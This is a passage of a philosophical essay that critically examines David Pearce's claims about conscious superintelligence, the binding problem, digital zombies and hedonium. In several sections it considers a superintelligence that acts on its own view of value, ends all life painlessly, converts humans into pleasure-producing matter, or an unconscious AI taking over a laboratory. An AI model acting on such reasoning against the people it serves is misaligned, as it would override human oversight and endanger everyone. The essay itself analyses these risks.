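Yudkowsky argued that Pearce's standard of understanding also applies to understanding a conscious paperclip maximizer. If nobody understands agony without being moved to stop it, then nobody understands the maximizer without being moved to make paperclips, and humans would be as ignorant about paperclips as the machine is about pain.

Pearce doubted that any feeling of value could be unconnected with pleasure and pain. He pointed out that nobody relishes being waterboarded. He said that even masochists enjoy pain only because it releases natural opioids, and that a drug blocking these would end the enjoyment. If some alien feeling of "clippiness" did exist, he thought humans should add a module to their brains to learn about it. He admitted that he was "floundering" over how a mind with both kinds of value would choose between them.

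The objection also works without an alien feeling. A human obsessive might feel ordinary ecstasy at the sight of paperclips. Pearce could reasonably say that the ecstasy is valuable and the paperclips are not, since other things could cause the same ecstasy. But to the obsessive, the paperclips are what matter. Someone who fully shared his experience but dismissed the paperclips would be rejecting part of what the experience seemed to reveal. Pearce does not allow anyone to reject what agony seems to reveal. He can treat the two cases differently only by assuming that pleasure and pain reveal real value and that other feelings do not. That assumption is hedonic realism, so understanding alone would not be enough to make the superintelligence act to end suffering.

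### The psychopath

A participant called Shminux offered a human counterexample. Psychopaths often understand other people's feelings very well, and they use that understanding to manipulate them.

Writing as davidpearce, Pearce conceded most of this. He agreed that a psychopath can often predict people better than they can predict themselves, and that he knows his victims suffer. But Pearce thinks the psychopath still has a cognitive defect, because he shares the self-centred illusion that nearly everyone has. Pearce said that a psychopath who could feel another person's experience as though it were his own could not wantonly harm that person.

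Like the egoist, the psychopath may know exactly what his victim's agony is like and still see no reason to end it. Mirror-touch synaesthesia might well improve his behaviour, but it would do so by making him feel pain when his victim does. This would give him a new reason to stop, which could be entirely selfish.

Pearce made a similar claim about people who enjoy watching others suffer. He said that their pleasure distorts their understanding of the victim's experience, since there is nothing enjoyable about panic. That may be true of some sadists, but others seem to enjoy the victim's panic because they know how awful it is. Pearce's reasoning would also imply that a calm paramedic misunderstands her patient's distress, because her feelings are nothing like the patient's.

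### Weak and strong preferences

Pearce also made an argument that he thought did not require moral realism. He claimed that it is irrational to favour a weak preference over a strong one for no good reason. His example was Jane, who wants a burger. The cow has a much stronger preference not to have its throat cut, but Jane's desire is more vivid to her. Pearce compared this with drinking late into the night despite a strong preference not to have a hangover the next day. In both cases, he said, an ideally rational Jane would satisfy the stronger preference.

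The hangover raises the same difficulty for Jane as next month's toothache does for the egoist. It may show that she ought to give weight to the cow's preference, but that is a moral claim, and she could reject it while still being good at getting what she wants. Pearce's principle therefore needs a moral premise, even if it does not need moral facts.

The principle also would not always favour ending suffering, because it ranks preferences by strength, regardless of what they are for. If a conscious being wanted paperclips more strongly than its victims wanted to avoid torture, the principle would favour the paperclips. Pearce would have to deny that such a being is possible or return to the claim that only pleasure and pain matter in themselves.

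### Understanding that would drive a person insane

In a 2026 post on HedWeb, Pearce wrote that anyone who understood suicidal despair or cluster headaches in more than a detached, abstract way would go insane. He added that he doesn't really understand what he is "nominally writing about".

This admission fits his view that most people hardly grasp what suffering is. But it also shows that people can act without full understanding, since Pearce has campaigned against suffering for over thirty years with only a detached understanding of it. Many other people have the same detached understanding and do very little, so he and they must differ partly in what they care about.

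Even a full understanding of suffering might not make a superintelligence act to end it. A full-spectrum superintelligence would have to feel a vast number of agonies and still be able to plan. It might keep them in a separate part of its mind, where they could not overwhelm it. But then the part that plans would know about the agony without feeling it, and Pearce would need another reason to think that part would care.

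If representing agony means feeling it, each agony the superintelligence represented would add another to the world. A mind that wanted to minimise suffering would therefore have a reason to understand as little of it in this way as possible.

Pearce's best answer would probably be that insanity is a human weakness, and that a better-designed mind could feel agony briefly and remember it. People who have had cluster headaches do remember them, and some work hard to spare others. But a memory of agony is much less awful than agony. If remembering agony is enough to understand it, then a mind can understand suffering without fully feeling it, and Pearce needs to explain in step 3 why this weaker kind of understanding must also bring a motive.

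### What each side means by intelligence

Much of the disagreement is about what "superintelligence" means. Bostrom asks what a powerful planner might do, while Pearce asks what a mind would do if it understood everything, including what it is like to be everyone else. Pearce grants that someone could program a machine without feelings to fill the world with either bliss or misery. Bostrom grants that an excellent planner might lack the ability to understand moral facts. Both therefore allow for a machine that turns people into paperclips, which would be just as dangerous even though Pearce would not call it a full-spectrum superintelligence.

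Pearce's use of "intelligence" is also closer to Bostrom's than it first appears. In 2012 Pearce wrote that the word, at least in common usage, refers to an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The paperclip maximizer has that ability by definition.

Even if everyone used words the same way, they would still disagree about how powerful a machine without experience could be. Pearce argued in 2012 that such a machine would struggle to outwit conscious beings because it could not understand what motivates them. It also could not calculate what every atom in their brains would do, since this would take longer than the age of the universe. But he accepted that statistics and observed habits can predict a good deal of human behaviour, and he thought it safest to remain agnostic about whether machines could ever match human skill at working out what others are thinking.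 His argument therefore does not show that an unfeeling machine would be weak.

The other disagreement is about whether a mind could feel agony fully and still choose to cause it. Yudkowsky thinks it could, if its designers kept the feeling separate from its choices. Pearce thinks it could not, but his examples all come from humans and other animals, in which evolution has connected pain to action. These examples give some support to the idea that very intelligent descendants of humans would oppose suffering. Pearce told LessWrong readers that his view is more credible if superintelligence comes from such descendants, as he expects, than if it comes from machines.

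## Which minds the argument covers, and what they would do to humanity

Pearce's argument applies only to minds that can feel. He thinks no digital computer can, so the argument would not cover a superintelligent successor to today's language models. He calls such systems digital zombies, meaning computer systems that behave intelligently but have no unified experience. This is looser than the usual philosophical sense of "zombie", which is an imaginary exact copy of a person that has no experience.

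Pearce's argument covers very simple animals. On HedWeb in 2026 he argued that the worm *C. elegans*, which is about a millimetre long and has 302 neurons, has a small mind, partly because it has opioid receptors like ours and seeks out morphine. He thinks the worm, unlike Claude, can bind its experience into a whole.

### The binding problem

When someone watches a cat run across a room, different groups of brain cells process its edges, colour and movement, yet the person sees one moving cat. The binding problem is the question of how separate brain processes make up one unified experience. Pearce credits the psychologist William James with first stating it clearly. Even if every brain cell had its own speck of experience, it is not obvious why billions of specks would add up to a person rather than a heap of "mind-dust". In 2012 Pearce compared the cells to the 1.3 billion people of China,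 who do not become a single mind no matter how much they communicate.

When binding partly fails, people may see only one object at a time (simultanagnosia) or be unable to see motion (akinetopsia). Pearce infers that animals that have to move quickly need binding. These conditions show that an animal needs to combine information, but not that it has to feel the result. Pearce himself distinguishes functional binding, which combines information, from phenomenal binding, which combines experience, and he criticises the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton for overlooking the difference.

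In HedWeb's *Social Media Unsorted Postings* (2025), Pearce uses a thought experiment to argue that computers lack phenomenal binding. He imagines replacing each 1 and 0 in a program with a speck of experience and running the program as before. The specks would change in the right order, but he sees no reason why they would join into one mind, however fast or complicated the program was. He thinks the same is true of a program that simulates an entire human brain.

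The same reasoning seems to rule out minds in brains, since brains also consist of separate cells that signal each other. Pearce accepts this, which is why he turns to quantum physics.

### A quantum explanation and its tests

In quantum mechanics, a system can be in a superposition, a combination of several possible states that physics treats as a single state. Pearce conjectures that the brain cells processing a cat's edges, colour and movement briefly share such a state, and that seeing a whole cat is what the state is like from the inside. He also has to assume that experience is the inner nature of everything physical. Waking life would be a rapid series of these states, like the frames of a film, and signals from the senses would select each state.

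The main objection is that the states would not last long enough. Contact with the surroundings breaks up a shared quantum state, a process called decoherence, and a warm, wet brain provides a lot of that contact. Pearce reports that the physicist Max Tegmark estimated in 2000 that large-scale quantum states in the brain would break up within about 10⁻¹³ seconds. Neurons fire up to about 200 times a second, so the gap between two signals is at least about fifty billion times longer than that.

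Pearce expects the states to last an even shorter time, a femtosecond (10⁻¹⁵ seconds) or less. He replies that the brain does not have to detect anything that quickly, and compares each state to a film frame, which can be brief and still be a whole picture. This explains how the states could be unified, but not how they could last long enough to help an animal find food.

Another difficulty is that Pearce thinks superpositions occur everywhere, so a computer chip should contain very brief ones too. He replies that computers work only because decoherence keeps their 1s and 0s separate, whereas brains evolved to use superpositions. This describes a difference in how brains and chips compute, but it doesn't explain why a superposition lasting a femtosecond should produce a unified experience, such as seeing a whole cat, in a brain but not in a chip.

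Pearce calls the conjecture "crazy stuff" and wants an experiment to test it. Interferometry reveals superpositions through the interference patterns they produce. He predicts that a future form of it, applied to the nervous system, will find patterns that exactly match the structure of experience, instead of noise. He tried to design such an experiment using laboratory-grown "mini-brains" but found the technical problems too daunting.

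Pearce has also proposed a test of silicon brain parts. Damage to the cortical area V4 can take away a person's colour vision, and he predicts that silicon replacements for the lost cells will never restore it. If patients with such implants saw colours again, that would be strong evidence against his view. If they didn't, the result would be harder to interpret, because the implants might be poor copies of the cells.

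Pearce is much surer that computers are zombies than that his quantum explanation is right. On HedWeb he calls himself "unreasonably certain" that Claude isn't conscious, but describes the quantum conjecture as tentative. These positions are hard to hold together. If the brain turned out to produce people's unified experiences without quantum effects, the lack of such effects would be no reason to deny experience to a computer, and Pearce would have to find some other difference between brains and computers.

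### The case for digital minds

The main opposing view is computational functionalism, according to which a system is conscious if and only if it carries out the right kind of computation. If this is right, silicon can support a mind as well as neurons can. On HedWeb, Pearce discusses a paper about this view by the researchers Chris Percy and Anders Sandberg.

A functionalist can argue that a program reproducing everything a person's neurons do would also report seeing a whole cat, and for the same reasons. It would then be strange if the person's report were true and the program's were false. Pearce replies that nobody will manage to build such a program. If someone appeared to succeed, Pearce would want to link the program to his own brain to check whether its report was true. He models this test on the Hogan sisters, conjoined twins whose brains are connected.

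In 2026 the biologist Richard Dawkins held that generative AI is sentient, and Pearce told him he had been "hoodwinked". Pearce points out that language models learn from text written by conscious people, so they would often claim to be conscious even if they felt nothing. This is a good reason to distrust a chatbot that says it is conscious, but it applies equally to one that denies having feelings.

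In 2026 Anthropic banned users from "needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its AI model Claude. On HedWeb, Pearce called the ban well-intentioned, but he thinks Anthropic would prevent more suffering by banning meat from its dining rooms. Yet he had said in 2025 that people who deny digital suffering must make sure they are not making a catastrophic moral error.

### Designing an AI to respect sentience

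If Pearce is right that digital computers cannot be conscious, his argument gives no assurance about what digital AI would do. A machine that cannot feel agony cannot be motivated by it, and Pearce accepts that such a machine could pursue misery as readily as bliss. He suggests that people could add a conscious module, which might in principle do anything a conscious mind can do. But the rest of the machine would still have no access to what the module felt.

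People would therefore have to build concern for sentient beings into an unfeeling AI. In 2025 Pearce proposed on HedWeb that engineers could design unfeeling but extremely intelligent AI to detect sentience reliably and "behave benignly towards it".

Detecting consciousness reliably requires a sound theory of it, as Pearce acknowledges. A detector based on his theory would look for quantum states, so it would detect consciousness in the worm but not in any digital mind. If functionalists are right, that could leave vast numbers of minds unprotected. A detector based on functionalism could make the opposite mistake, which would divert help from animals to machines that feel nothing.

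What counts as benign is also hard to specify. Pearce has suggested that the Buddha's teaching about the end of suffering would make a good goal for a superintelligence. But he then asked whether the most compassionate option might be euthanasia, and he worries that a machine told to end suffering "might opt for the most elegant solution". He prefers to speak of phasing out *involuntary* suffering, but killing everyone painlessly would end that too.

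The minds that Pearce's argument covers may also arrive too late to help, because digital AI does not depend on the genetic changes that they require. Pearce expects full-spectrum superintelligences to be genetically altered descendants of humans, with AI implanted in their brains. In 2012 he thought that improvements passed from parents to children would take hundreds or perhaps thousands of years, although he expected adults who edited their own genes to progress faster.

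### Pearce's changing view of unconscious AI

This gap would matter less if a machine without feelings could never become very capable. In 2012 Pearce gave several reasons to doubt that it could. He listed six abilities for a full-spectrum superintelligence and thought faster computers would clearly improve only one, the mathematical and verbal reasoning that IQ tests measure. He contrasted a clumsy walking robot with a bumblebee, whose brain is the size of a sesame seed. He also argued that a digital computer has no self to understand and no mind to improve, so people who spoke of an explosion in artificial intelligence were projecting human qualities onto machines. He thought the greatest danger was human nature, especially men's readiness to make war.

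By 2025 Pearce was far more impressed by AI, and said he would trust a chatbot's opinion on most subjects over that of more than 99.99% of humans. But he remained sceptical that "ignoramus AI" threatened the existence of life, because he thought it had no knowledge of conscious experience. He challenged people who fear human extinction from AI to show that consciousness makes no difference to general intelligence.

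Consciousness may perform important functions in human brains that machines can perform without it. Pearce's favourite example is Stockfish, a chess program that beats every human player but, in his view, experiences nothing.

By 2026 the rise of transformers, the type of AI behind current language models, had "completely blindsided" Pearce. On HedWeb he was "very cautious" about setting any upper limit to what unconscious AI could do. In 2012 he had predicted that digital computers would never run software smart enough to understand its own ignorance, but he now said that AI could explain the binding problem more clearly than almost any human. He still denied that digital zombies would inherit the Earth, but he wondered whether to revise his timescales and mentioned dark possibilities, involving biological weapons, that he preferred not to discuss.

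Pearce cites evidence that counts against his older claims. On HedWeb he points to a new study in which AI-generated stories received higher ratings than human-written ones, and writes that unconscious AI now outperforms humans in most cognitive domains. Writing a good story seems to require some grasp of what people think and feel, which is another of the six abilities on his list.

If Pearce is right that these models feel nothing, then a great deal of intelligent work does not require consciousness; otherwise, he is wrong about digital zombies. Some tasks may still require a conscious mind, and Pearce's best candidate is exploring what unfamiliar experiences are like. But a machine without that ability could still take over a laboratory or design a virus.

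### Benevolence and friendliness to humans

A full-spectrum superintelligence that cared about all suffering might still be dangerous to people. In 2012 Pearce wrote that its benevolence would not favour humans, just as it would not favour "Aryans". He doubted that it would want "omnivorous killer apes" to continue in their present form. Humans kill billions of animals for food, and a mind that felt the animals' pain would have a strong reason to stop the killing, which it could do by changing what people eat or by altering people themselves.

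Pearce thinks such a mind could not wantonly hurt anyone, but might turn a person's matter and energy into a "blissful smart angel". He compares the end of humanity as we know it to small children disappearing by growing up. The comparison is reassuring only if the person survives the change. An adult has the child's memories and developed gradually from the child, but someone whose atoms now make up a different mind has died, even if the new mind is very happy.

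The extreme case is utilitronium, or hedonium, hypothetical matter arranged to produce the most pleasure possible. Nobody knows what it would consist of, and Pearce leaves open whether the ideal would be a few planet-sized minds or a vast number of tiny ones. Either way, the matter in human bodies could produce more pleasure in another form. A classical utilitarian who gives future pleasure the same weight as present pleasure therefore seems obliged to convert humans along with everything else within reach. Pearce calls this expansion a "utilitronium shockwave". He distinguishes it from a machine that only stimulates its own pleasure, which would threaten others less, just as a heroin addict isn't driven to turn everyone else into addicts.

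### Ending suffering and maximising bliss

Some invented numbers show how ending suffering differs from maximising bliss.

| Future | Happiness | Suffering | Happiness minus suffering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life as it is now | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| No life at all | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradients of bliss | 900 | 0 | 900 |
| Utilitronium | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

A classical utilitarian would choose utilitronium, even though a world of gradients of bliss is almost as happy and could still contain people. Someone who counted only suffering would rank the last three futures equally. Pearce's negative utilitarianism uses happiness to break ties, so it should also favour utilitronium. In 2026 he said on HedWeb that he was relaxed about either happy future, but he also called it irrational to prefer the one with less bliss. On the same page he described his view that matter and energy should become hedonium as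 "not widely shared".

The table leaves out suffering during the transition. If rewriting the genomes of every species takes a century, animals will suffer throughout it. A painless and immediate end to all life would prevent this, so a negative utilitarian machine would choose it without needing the tiebreaker. Efilists, who believe that sentient life should end because of the suffering it contains, raise this objection against Pearce.

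Pearce rejects extinction mainly for political reasons. Most people love life, and talk of ending it turns possible allies into enemies. That is a good reason for a human campaigner, but a superintelligence that could act alone would not need allies. Pearce also values human survival because only humans can redesign nature so that other animals flourish. That reason would no longer apply once AI could do this without humans.

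### Pearce's theory of value against his ethics

Pearce's hedonic realism makes the threat to humans harder to dismiss, because he thinks that if value is part of nature, it favours classical utilitarianism. In 2026, responding to Elon Musk's advice to make AI as truthful and curious as possible, he said that classical utilitarianism is "inconsistent with long-term human survival". He asked what would happen if such an AI discovered better uses for matter and energy than *Homo sapiens*.

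A mind that learned the facts about value as Pearce understands them would therefore think that enough bliss could outweigh agony, which is not Pearce's own ethical view. He illustrates the problem with a genie who offers to make everyone else vastly happier if Pearce suffers vastly more. A classical utilitarian apparently has to accept, but Pearce thinks even the most committed one would balk. A superintelligence that accepted would probably still remove most suffering, because the same matter could produce pleasure instead. But it would allow or even cause agony whenever this produced enough bliss elsewhere, so ending suffering would not be its overriding aim.

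Pearce could avoid this by holding that the priority of suffering is a fact a superintelligence would discover. He would then have to explain what in nature makes suffering outweigh any amount of happiness, and his remarks about classical utilitarianism suggest he doesn't think anything does. A superintelligence that accepted this priority would also have the negative utilitarian's reason to end all life quickly.

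### Gradients of bliss as a safer aim

In practice, Pearce responds by campaigning for gradients of bliss. He knows that the phrase "ending suffering" worries people who study human extinction, and he says that describing a happy future makes clear that he wants paradise rather than oblivion.

This aim is a better instruction for an AI because it specifies what should exist as well as what should not. An empty universe would not satisfy it. Neither would uniform bliss, because moods would still have to respond to events, which Pearce considers necessary for intelligent action. The aim also has wider appeal than utilitarianism. Pearce argues that Kantians, Buddhists and Aristotelians could all accept a higher hedonic set-point, and that people could keep their existing values and relationships.

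He has also suggested a compromise in which free societies on Earth live by gradients of bliss while AI converts the surrounding cosmos into hedonium. Sparing Earth would sacrifice very little pleasure because it is such a small part of the reachable universe, but a strict classical utilitarian would still want to convert it.

Gradients of bliss are thus a safer aim for an AI that takes its goals from people. Pearce's full-spectrum superintelligence would instead act on its own understanding of value, and he gives no reason to think it would stop at gradients of bliss. In 2025 he suggested on HedWeb that this stage might be only transitional, and that life could later come arbitrarily close to pure hedonium.
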